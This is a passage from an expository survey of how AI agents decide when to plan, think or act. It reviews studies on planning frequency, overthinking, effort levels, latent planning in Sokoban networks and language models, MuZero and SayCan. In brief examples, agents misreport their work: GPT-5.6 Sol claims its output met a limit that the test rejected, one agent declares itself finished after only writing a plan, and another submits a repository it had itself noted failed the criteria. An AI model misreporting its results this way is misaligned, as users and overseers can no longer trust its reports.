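If the first round pointed to A, a second round pointing to B would only bring the agent back to its original 60% for A, so it would choose A whatever the second round showed. If the first round pointed to B, a second could change the agent's mind, but the gain is slightly too small to justify it.

An agent that looks only one round ahead can undervalue deliberation, because a second round may be worth running for the sake of a third. Suppose the agent runs a second round, and a third only if the second disagrees with the first. If the first round pointed to A, this plan adds less than 6 and costs more than 10 on average, so the agent should stop. If the first round pointed to B, the plan raises the chance of being right from 73% to 87%, a gain of 14.5 for an average cost of 10.9, so the agent should continue.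 The example overstates the value of extra rounds because it assumes independent errors, and a model that misread the code the first time may well misread it the same way again.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, and doing it before every step of deliberation would use up the time it was meant to save. Horvitz and colleagues proposed analysing records of past problem-solving offline, so that the agent has less to work out under time pressure. Training can do something similar for a language model, if the training rewards ending deliberation at the right time.

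### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that has settled on a plan must also decide how often to reconsider it. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this in a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and the agent scores by reaching them. A *bold* agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* one reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly.

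A calculation shows how this depends on how long planning takes. Suppose every hole is ten moves away and each move takes one unit of time. The bold agent plans once and doesn't notice that its hole has vanished until it arrives. The cautious agent plans before every move and heads for a new hole as soon as it sees the old one has gone. This is the number of holes each would reach per 100 units of time.

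| | 1% chance per unit of time that the hole vanishes | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, planning takes 0.1 units | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Cautious, planning takes 0.1 units | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Bold, planning takes 1 unit | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Cautious, planning takes 1 unit | 4.5 | 1.3 |

Which agent does better depends on the world when planning is quick, but the bold agent does better in both worlds when planning is slow. The cautious agent takes 20 units of time to reach a hole, compared with 11 for the bold agent, and the hole is also more likely to vanish during the longer journey.

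Shakey's executor avoided much of this trade-off because it could quickly check the plan against listed preconditions and run the slower planner only when the check failed. A plan written in ordinary sentences has no such list, so a language model usually has to reread the plan and reason about whether it still holds.

### How often to write a new plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, applied the same reasoning to agents built on language models. Let $c_t$ be everything the agent has in its prompt at step $t$, $p_{t-1}$ its current plan and $p_t$ a new one. If $V(c_t, p)$ is the reward the agent can expect from here on with plan $p$, the advantage of planning is

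$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\big]$$

The agent should write a new plan only when this exceeds the cost,

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

Planning uses tokens, causes delay, and can make behaviour unstable, because an agent that keeps writing mediocre plans keeps changing direction. Paglieri and colleagues write this instability as $k f (1 - \bar Q)$, where $f$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar Q$ is the average quality of its plans and $k$ is a constant. Planning at every fourth step instead of every step would cut this term to a quarter. But they never computed it, and a full account of expected reward would already include the harm done by changing direction, so the term is best read as an explanation of why $A_{\text{plan}}$ can be negative.

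Llama 3.3 70B was tested without any special training on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. The model earned 0.343 of the maximum reward when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used 69 times as many tokens as never planning and gained almost nothing. In many of its uses, ReAct also writes a thought before every action, so this result is evidence against doing that by default.

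In a second game, the agent had to navigate a network while seeing only the connections near it. The agent that planned at every step returned to the place it had just left more often than any other agent, as expected from the instability cost. Agents that never planned also doubled back a lot.

Planning at an intermediate frequency tended to work best, but there were clear exceptions. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse on Crafter the more it planned. In the network game, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no plan or with a single one at the start, perhaps because the game was too easy for it to need more. Some of Gemini's losses on Crafter came from confusing the plan marker with the markers it had learned for its own reasoning, which has little to do with the value of planning. Even at its best planning frequency, the 70B model scored only 0.036 higher on Crafter than when it never planned.

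Models told to plan "only when necessary" tended to plan always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained the 8B model to choose when to plan. Some versions learned from 1,024 example games in which the 70B model had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps, some from reinforcement learning on Crafter, and some from the examples followed by reinforcement learning. For comparison, the researchers trained a counterpart to each version only to act, removing the plans from any example games it learned from.

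| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Examples only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

With reinforcement learning alone, the planning model performed worse than an otherwise identical model that did not plan, and it wrote about 21 times as many tokens. After training on examples, the planning model performed better than the other, and adding reinforcement learning widened its lead. The trained 8B model scored 0.387, slightly above the 70B model's best result of 0.379, and used 85% fewer tokens.

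That last comparison reflects training more than planning, because the 70B model had no training on Crafter. The fairest measure of what planning added is 0.387 against 0.298 in the bottom row. Even there, the planning model had also learned from the larger model's plans, which explain why a good player acts as it does, so some of the gain may come from those explanations rather than from writing plans during the game.

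Reinforcement learning also made the agent plan less often and more briefly. GPT-5 mini classified 20% of the final agent's plans as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as replaced for good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. An early penalty for overly frequent planning made the agent stop planning entirely. In a later test, a per-token penalty reduced planning but hardly lowered the score, possibly because the network had absorbed some of the planning into its weights.

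### What the overthinking score measures

An agent can also go wrong by staying in its own reasoning when it should be looking at the environment. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for this in the records of 19 models trying to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The paper's abstract counts 4,018 records and its results section 3,908. The researchers describe three patterns:

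- In *analysis paralysis*, the agent plans at length and does little. One agent, asked to add a command-line option, wrote a plan of 20 steps and then declared itself finished.
- In *rogue actions*, it issues several commands that depend on each other in one turn, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In *premature disengagement*, it stops because of its own prediction. After an error reported a missing file, one agent immediately said it couldn't solve the problem without help.

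Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each record and scored it from 0 to 10. A low score meant the agent was responding to its environment, and a score of 8 or more meant the agent had lost contact with it. Claude's instructions described the three patterns without using the word "overthinking", and the record didn't show whether the fix had passed the tests. As a check, four experts scored 20 records by hand. The reported rank correlation of 0.8 between their scores and Claude's appears to compare average scores for only four models. A correlation of 0.8 across four models means the two rankings differ by swapping two adjacent models, and random rankings would agree at least this well one time in six.

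Models with higher average scores fixed fewer bugs. Each additional point was associated with a success rate 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 lower among the others. Reasoning models also had higher scores on average, 3.5 against 2.2, though this gap is far smaller than the "nearly three times higher" in the paper's introduction.

These correlations don't show that long thought causes failure. They compare whole models, and a weak model may both fail more and reason more instead of acting when its commands keep failing. The smaller models did have higher scores in the two families that came in several sizes. A hard bug could also cause both long reasoning and a failed repair. The score also partly measures failure itself, because it counts giving up at the first error, and an agent that does so has almost certainly not fixed the bug, however briefly it thought.

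A model that thinks for longer can have a lower overthinking score. OpenAI's o1 averaged 2.8 at low reasoning effort and 2.4 at high effort. When o1 used its native format for tool calls, its score fell from 2.4 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, so part of what looked like overthinking was probably trouble with the non-native format.

Comparing attempts by the same model on the same task removes differences in ability and difficulty. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at low effort twice per task and kept the attempt that the judge gave the lower score. The kept attempts succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 21.0% for a single low-effort attempt and 29.1% for a single high-effort one. Running two low-effort attempts cost $800, while one high-effort attempt cost $1,400. The score therefore carries useful information about individual attempts. But the judge could have been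 recognising attempts that had already gone wrong, and the percentages appear to be based on about 100 tasks, so the improvement may amount to six tasks.

A model might think too long simply because nothing in its training discouraged it. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) models reasoning as a series of moves, a certain number of which must make progress before the answer is right. Training maximises

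$$J_\lambda = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the length of the reasoning and $\lambda$ is the price of each step. When $\lambda$ is zero, another step may help and can never hurt, so the model has no reason to stop. This is the value of computation with its last term left out. In a real agent, extra thought can also talk the model out of a good action, so even a reward without a price on length may discourage some of it.

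### Looking instead of thinking

The agent choosing between two edits could also have made edit A and run the tests. If running them subtracts 5 from the value and the agent switches to edit B when they fail, it ends up with a working fix and a net value of about 95. Tracing the code once had a net value of 80 − 8 = 72, and adding more rounds whenever worthwhile would raise this only to about 74.

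Thinking can't match this, because the reasoning text $z$ depends only on the history $h_t$, the model's weights and some random draws. None of these learns anything more about the environment while the model thinks. For any fact $F$ that is still uncertain given what the agent has, this means

$$I(F; z \mid h_t) = 0$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the weights are fixed. A new observation comes from the environment and can depend on $F$, so its mutual information with $F$ can be positive. However, this concerns what an ideal reasoner could conclude. A real model can still gain a great deal from thought when the answer follows from code it has already read.

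*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared spending tokens on longer reasoning before each action with spending them on more interaction. An agent using Gemma 3 12B succeeded on 23.8% of 62 WebArena tasks with ordinary reasoning before each action. The researchers then told the agent to think again whenever it declared a task finished, after which it could continue using the website. Success rose to at least 28%. Spending a similar number of tokens on longer reasoning before each action, or on sampling several actions and taking a vote, raised the original rate by less than three percentage points.

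The agent changed its decision about 25% of the time after a re-check, compared with 15% when the prompt made it think longer before acting. When it thought longer, it mostly reordered the same subtasks. After one re-check, the agent noticed that it had only looked at an address it was supposed to change.

The comparison isn't clean, because a re-check is also a round of thought. The gain could come from thinking after seeing where the actions led, or from the chance to act again. Letting some agents re-check without returning to the website could separate these explanations. The gain is also only about three tasks out of 62, and too many re-checks confused the agent, especially on map tasks.

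Shen and colleagues then trained the same model by reinforcement learning. In one version, they raised the step limit from 10 to 30 during training, so that the agent learned to finish short tasks before it learned to explore. WebVoyager, the second benchmark here, uses live websites. These are success rates in percent.

| Gemma 3 12B | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
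| Limit fixed at 10 steps | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| Limit fixed at 30 steps | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

With a high limit from the start, the agent learned to wander. With the rising limit, it learned to go back and search again when needed, and its reasoning before each action became shorter. In one task, it had to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with good ratings. It abandoned one recipe because of a pop-up and another because it gave no temperature, then found a third that met every condition.

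More interaction didn't fix every weakness. When the agent was asked for a code repository from 2022, it found one from 2021, wrote that it didn't meet the criteria and submitted it anyway. A little more thought before submitting might have helped. Thinking before acting is also more valuable when an action can't be undone. An agent can undo an edit after a failed test, but the cook in the simulated kitchen couldn't decontaminate the vegetables.

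### Models trained to think between tool calls

ReAct used examples in the prompt to get models to alternate between thought and action. Many newer models learn to do this in training. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) calls this *interleaved thinking*, with the earlier reasoning kept in context.

It is unclear whether an agent needs to keep its earlier reasoning. MiniMax's model did better on agent tasks when its reasoning was kept, especially in software engineering and long searches, and *DeepTool* (2026) found gains on all seven of its benchmarks. But in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all past reasoning raised the average score on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut input by about 63%, though most of the rise came from one of the four task types. Models may differ because they were trained differently, and what the agent must remember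 also varies. An agent can reread a file, but it has to work out a discarded conclusion again.

Deleting some of an agent's reasoning before it acts is a more direct test of whether reasoning causes success. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* with Kimi K3, whose full reasoning is visible. At every turn, a second model marked reasoning that was repetitive or added nothing, and the program deleted it. Kimi then chose its action again from what remained. MCP-Atlas is a benchmark of general tool use.

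| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified, solved | MCP-Atlas, solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the text) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| Everything | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The tasks and the model stayed the same, so the 16-point drop on software bugs can't be due to harder tasks producing longer reasoning. Kimi's reasoning helped it, though nearly half the text was unnecessary. The drop may exaggerate the benefit, because a model trained to act after reasoning could be disrupted when the reasoning is missing. *PRIOR* (2026) also found that the content of the reasoning before each tool call matters more than its total length. Removing intermediate reasoning steps from a model's training examples lowered its later accuracy, even when the total length was comparable.

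The evidence for higher effort settings is more favourable now than it was a year ago. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which covered models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, raising effort from low to the highest setting increased Claude Opus 5.5's success rate by 26.3 percentage points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 13.5. The largest gains were in the models whose reasoning increased most at higher effort.

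Higher effort in that test used up to 57 times as many reasoning tokens, but also up to 3.8 times as many turns. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in software repair, where GPT-5.6 Sol made 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra high on tasks it solved at every setting. With these models, raising the effort leads to more observations as well as more reasoning. The gains therefore don't contradict Shen and colleagues, and they can't show how much the extra reasoning would have helped on its own.

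Returns still diminish as effort increases. Across Zeng and colleagues' four benchmarks, Kimi K3's success rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort. Going from high to maximum effort used another 0.8 million tokens without a measurable gain, and 81% of those tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change. Not all of that was a mistake, since an agent can't know beforehand which problems more thought will solve. Zeng and colleagues allow for this by separating plain repetition from *detours*, which were reasonable when the agent tried them and unnecessary only in hindsight. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), coding agents searched for good statistical models. Extra effort most clearly affected the resources they used, and it improved only some measures of quality.

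Turning the effort down doesn't reliably save money, because an agent that thinks too little can use more tokens on the actions it takes as a result. With reasoning off, Kimi wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its messages and tool calls on two of the benchmarks as it did at low effort, and used more tokens overall for slightly worse results. In the harder version of *ScrambleToolBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

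The best amount of thought varies from task to task, and models are poor at predicting it. When Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own effort level from the task description, the models did no better overall than random choice. *ARES* (2026) trained a separate model to choose the effort for each step, so that opening a known web address gets little thought and navigating a complicated site gets more. This cut reasoning tokens by up to 52.7% compared with constant high effort, with little loss of success.

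Sun and colleagues tested an even simpler rule, in which the agent starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an external check fails. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. For Kimi K3, success rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and the cost fell by 30%. Part of the improvement comes from allowing two attempts where the comparison allowed one, and the rule raised costs on this benchmark for four of the eight models. If a user is waiting, their time also costs more than the tokens. Priced at the average US wage, waiting made up over 80% of GPT-5.6 Terra's total cost on Terminal-Bench.

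The rule needs a check that the agent can't override with its own reasoning. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test rejected that output and passed the low-effort attempt.

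## Planning that happens without words

Nearly all of the deliberation discussed so far has been text that researchers could read, count or delete. But an agent can behave as if it had a plan without writing anything. Researchers often can't tell from its moves alone whether it worked out a route inside its network or reached the goal through a series of good reflexes, one for each situation.

To show that an agent has an internal plan, researchers must decode a future action from the network's activations well before the agent takes it, and show that changing the decoded content changes what the agent does later. Decoding alone isn't enough. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but writing them takes no planning. Editing the activations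 just before the action isn't enough either, because the edit may affect the output directly rather than through a plan.

### A puzzle agent without a world model

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network to play levels with four boxes. They gave it no model of the game to predict the result of a move, and no search program to try moves in advance. The network was recurrent, meaning that it kept an internal state from one step to the next, and it ran its three layers three times before every move.

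This agent solved 99% of ordinary test levels. The next best design, a large network without such a memory, failed four times as often. The agent's performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes.

Guez and colleagues then replaced up to ten of the agent's first moves with actions that did nothing. The board stayed the same, so the agent received no new information, but its network kept computing. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. An agent that always responded to a given board in the same way would have gained nothing from the wait. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve either.

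The researchers judged planning by its effects, which were solving new layouts, learning from little data and making use of extra time. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. But an agent might show all three effects by following complicated rules of thumb, so later researchers looked inside the network to check whether it was planning.

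### Decoding a route and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a similar agent. For every square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never". Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe was given only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. Probes given the board itself did much worse, so the network had probably already computed most of this information.

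The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the network kept computing, and the routes increasingly matched the agent's later moves.

To test whether the agent used these routes, they edited them. If $g$ stands for the activations at a square and $w_k$ for the probe's vector for direction $k$, the probe's score for that direction is $w_k \cdot g$. Adding $w_k$ to the activations raises the score by a fixed amount:

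$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved between 90% and 99% of the levels by the long route, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% when they used random vectors of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

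Edits to squares some way ahead therefore changed the direction in which the agent set off, as they should if the network uses these activations as a route. But the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, so the test doesn't show that the agent would have kept to the long route by itself. It probably wouldn't have, since Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that their agent usually formed and followed a better plan once they stopped forcing a poor one on it.

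Taufeeque and colleagues used much harder levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. They also compared how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit based on it changed the agent's action as intended. The prediction score below penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The last column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives worked.

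| What the probe decodes | Prediction score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but edits based on it hardly affected the agent. A researcher who had only decoded the activations could easily have mistaken this information for part of the plan. Edits to the box directions had a strong effect, except that the agent often kept its original move when the new one would have trapped a box.

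The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching any box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level. The decoded plan improved faster during circles than during other steps, and making the agent stay idle for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent followed the same path as it had after circling for at least the next 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. The agent seems to have learned to walk in circles because this gave its network time to compute before an irreversible push.

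### How the network builds the route

The same research group analysed the network's internals in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) and found that they could read its plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of many *channels*, each with one value for every square of the board. In some of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high value means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction.

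The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until the two ends meet. A wall adds a negative value, which the same weights carry back along the route. This erases the last few steps, so another route can form. If two routes for the same box compete, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

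Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The group of path channels is larger, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3%. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level, whose solution it can't have remembered from training.

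It is less clear whether the network performs a search. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. It tentatively concluded that the network did not do this, because the researchers couldn't find anything that represented a plan's value. The competing routes found in 2025 come much closer to meeting this definition, but the network doesn't calculate how long a route is. It favours short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and researchers could exploit this to make it choose the longer of two.

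More recent work suggests that such a plan can keep developing while the agent moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), recurrent Sokoban agents did best with two to four layers, while agents without memory benefited from more layers. A two-layer agent began with a less complete plan than a four-layer agent but caught up over the next few moves.

These results come from small networks whose memory has the same layout as the board, which makes a route easy to store. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban network of a different type. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

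### Rhymes chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose the rhyme for a couplet before it reached the last word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model could also write such a couplet by improvising until the last word and then picking one that rhymes.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the researchers' main test. Patterns of activation associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these patterns and added one for "green" at different positions in the text, but this changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a word's pattern in this way made the model end its line with that word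 70% of the time.

The words before the final one changed too. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", in which the earlier words lead naturally to "habit". Anthropic's researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen define this kind of planning by two conditions. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write both that word (*forward planning*) and a context that suits it (*backward planning*). For example, to correctly continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an" rather than "a".

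Of the five Qwen3 models examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "a" or "an" to suit the coming noun. The smallest always wrote "a". Strengthening the activations for the coming noun made models that had failed much more likely to write "an", and removing those activations made the successful models do worse. On couplets, edits made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning.

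Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism. Editing one token at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme in the second line and the words before it. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After an edit towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

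That may be too strong, because of where they made the edits. For each model, they edited either the line break or the last word before it, whichever worked better. An edit at the last word might only change the sound that the model later rhymes with, as if the first line had ended differently. A model that doesn't plan its rhyme before reaching the final word would then also produce the new rhyme.

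A separate test of backward planning avoids this problem. The model was given only the second line, without its final rhyme, and asked to complete it. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words lead towards the rhyme, though some of this effect could come from the two lines sharing a subject.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the two positions separately in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the line break. Replacing the activations there with those from a poem with another rhyme made Gemma 3 27B produce that rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer, but had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. In those two models, replacing the activations at the last word worked well. They had the rhyme available at the line break but didn't use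 it, much as the Sokoban agent mostly didn't use the decoded next box. Size can't be the only factor, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as the Gemma one.

Very small models seem to improvise. Jacopin tested four with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing every layer's activations at the line break produced the new rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. Adding a word's pattern there usually made that word the *first* word of the next line. Edits aimed at the rhyme worked only right before it, where they act almost directly on the output. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) likewise found that Gemma 2 2B improvised the poem that Claude had planned. On short programming problems, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

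Jacopin treats the negative result as limiting Anthropic's finding, not refuting it. The models were far smaller than Claude, and the method for finding the patterns was different.

### Search that trains a reflex

An agent can also benefit from planning done before it has to act. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, combines a network with an explicit search. It learns an abstract model of the game without being given the rules for what follows a move, and searches through possible futures in that model. The model doesn't have to predict what the screen will look like.

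The search chooses a move and also trains the network. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the network gives to move $a$ before searching, and $N(a)$ the number of times the search tries that move. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$-\sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a), \qquad \pi(a) = \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}$$

which is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$. Suppose the network gives move A 30% and move B 70%, but the search finds A more promising and tries it in 40 of 50 simulations. The training target is then 80% for A and 20% for B. After enough training, the network will prefer A in similar positions before any search has begun. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the two reinforce each other, since search provides better training targets and a better-trained network improves later searches.

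Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, changed or removed parts of MuZero's planning to find out where planning mattered. In most environments, search helped mainly during learning, by providing training targets and by leading the agent to more informative experiences. Simple, shallow searches often worked as well as deeper ones. When the trained agent had to act in unfamiliar conditions, search helped only slightly, and only with a very accurate model.

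These results are six years old, and they may reflect the test environments as much as planning itself. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular environments don't require sophisticated reasoning. Researchers have since extended MuZero to learn from less data or from recorded games, and to handle chance and more complicated sets of actions. Search at decision time can also still help. On the hardest Sokoban levels in the 2019 study, the best network alone solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% in ten hours.

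Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to play chess using the judgements of Stockfish, a program that searches very large numbers of positions. The resulting network plays strongly without searching. "Amortized" means that most of the computation for planning happens during training, and the results are reused in many later decisions.

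Later that year, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) described networks that recognise some kinds of position that leading chess programs misjudge. In one tournament game, the program Lc0, using one of these networks, drew from a lost position by building a fortress that its opponent, Stockfish, could not break. Stockfish had searched 11 billion positions and rated its own advantage at +7, where +3 already means a winning chance of over 99%. Lc0 also searches, so the game doesn't show how well the network would have done without search.

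### Stored results or a stored method

A sceptic can say that networks like these don't plan and have only stored the results of search. This almost literally describes the chess network trained on Stockfish's judgements. It can't rely on looking up answers, because chess games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded. But it could learn to recognise a good move in a new position without representing any of the moves that should follow, so strong play isn't evidence of an internal plan. Bush and colleagues mention earlier evidence of look-ahead inside a chess-playing network, which suggests that some of these networks do more than recognise good moves.

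The sceptical reading fits the Sokoban network less well. The network had no search program to imitate. Trial and error could also have left it with a store of good moves, but that wouldn't explain why its routes improve while the board stays the same, or how stronger connections let it solve a board 16 times the size of those it trained on. It seems to have learned a method for constructing routes. Some might still not call this planning, because the network has only a partial model of the game, but that disagreement is more about the word than about what the network does.

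When an agent built on a language model writes no plan in its log, it may still have planned internally, or the action may have needed only a well-trained reflex. When training makes an agent write fewer plans, as it did in the game Crafter, either could be the reason. Researchers would have to decode and edit the agent's activations to find out.

The known internal plans of language models are also short, covering a word or a line of verse, while the Sokoban network's plan covers dozens of moves. One likely reason is that the Sokoban network feeds the output of its last layer back into its first, so every idle step allows a longer chain of computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can extend the chain only by writing something down.

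## Plans carried out by someone else

Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts has no permission to edit files, so it writes a sentence telling a programmer to fix the mix-up of seconds and milliseconds. A competent programmer could make the repair from that sentence, but a program that can only apply exact edits could not. A plan's score should therefore be $V(\pi, e)$, the chance of reaching the goal when executor $e$ works from plan $\pi$, rather than $V(\pi)$, which ignores the executor.

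### A robot that multiplies two scores

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used Google's PaLM-540B to plan tasks for a kitchen robot to carry out. A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one. Their system, SayCan, therefore let the model choose only among skills the robot had already learned, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge".

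For every skill, the model gives the probability $p(\ell \mid i)$ that the description $\ell$ would come next in a text that starts with the user's instruction $i$. A second network looks at the robot's current situation $s$ and estimates the probability $p(c \mid s, \ell)$ that the robot would complete the skill if it tried now. This network learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward it predicts is an estimate of the chance of success. The robot performs the skill with the highest product,

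$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\; p(\ell \mid i)\, p(c \mid s, \ell)$$

and the software adds that skill to the prompt and scores all of them again, until the model chooses "done".

Here is the spilled drink with invented numbers and only two skills.

| Situation | Skill | Useful | Possible now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponge in view | Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| No sponge in view | Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
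| Sponge in view | Pick up the sponge | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Sponge in view | Find a sponge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

At first the language model ranks picking up the sponge highest, but the robot can't do that yet, so it looks for one instead. Once the robot has found a sponge, picking it up takes priority over searching.

Multiplying usefulness by feasibility is a rough rule because it treats the probability of a piece of text as the chance that a completed skill makes progress. It can also favour an easy step that achieves little. If picking up a slippery can scored 0.6 for usefulness and 0.1 for feasibility, its product would be 0.06, and "go to the table", with scores of 0.08 and 0.95, would beat it with 0.076.

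Ahn and colleagues scored plans and results separately. Human raters judged whether the chosen skills were right for the instruction, and then watched to see whether the robot did what the user had asked.

| | Correct plan | Task carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Practice kitchen, 101 instructions | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen, same instructions | 81% | 60% |
| Drawer tasks, 21 instructions | 100% | 33% |

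Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected the planning, but the robot failed much more often. On tasks with drawers, every plan was correct, but two thirds of the attempts failed because the robot couldn't reliably chain its drawer skills together.

The feasibility estimate also improved the plans themselves. Without it, the share of correct plans in the practice kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. On the 11 instructions that depended most on the robot's current situation, the share fell from 64% to 18%.

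### A checker between the planner and the executor

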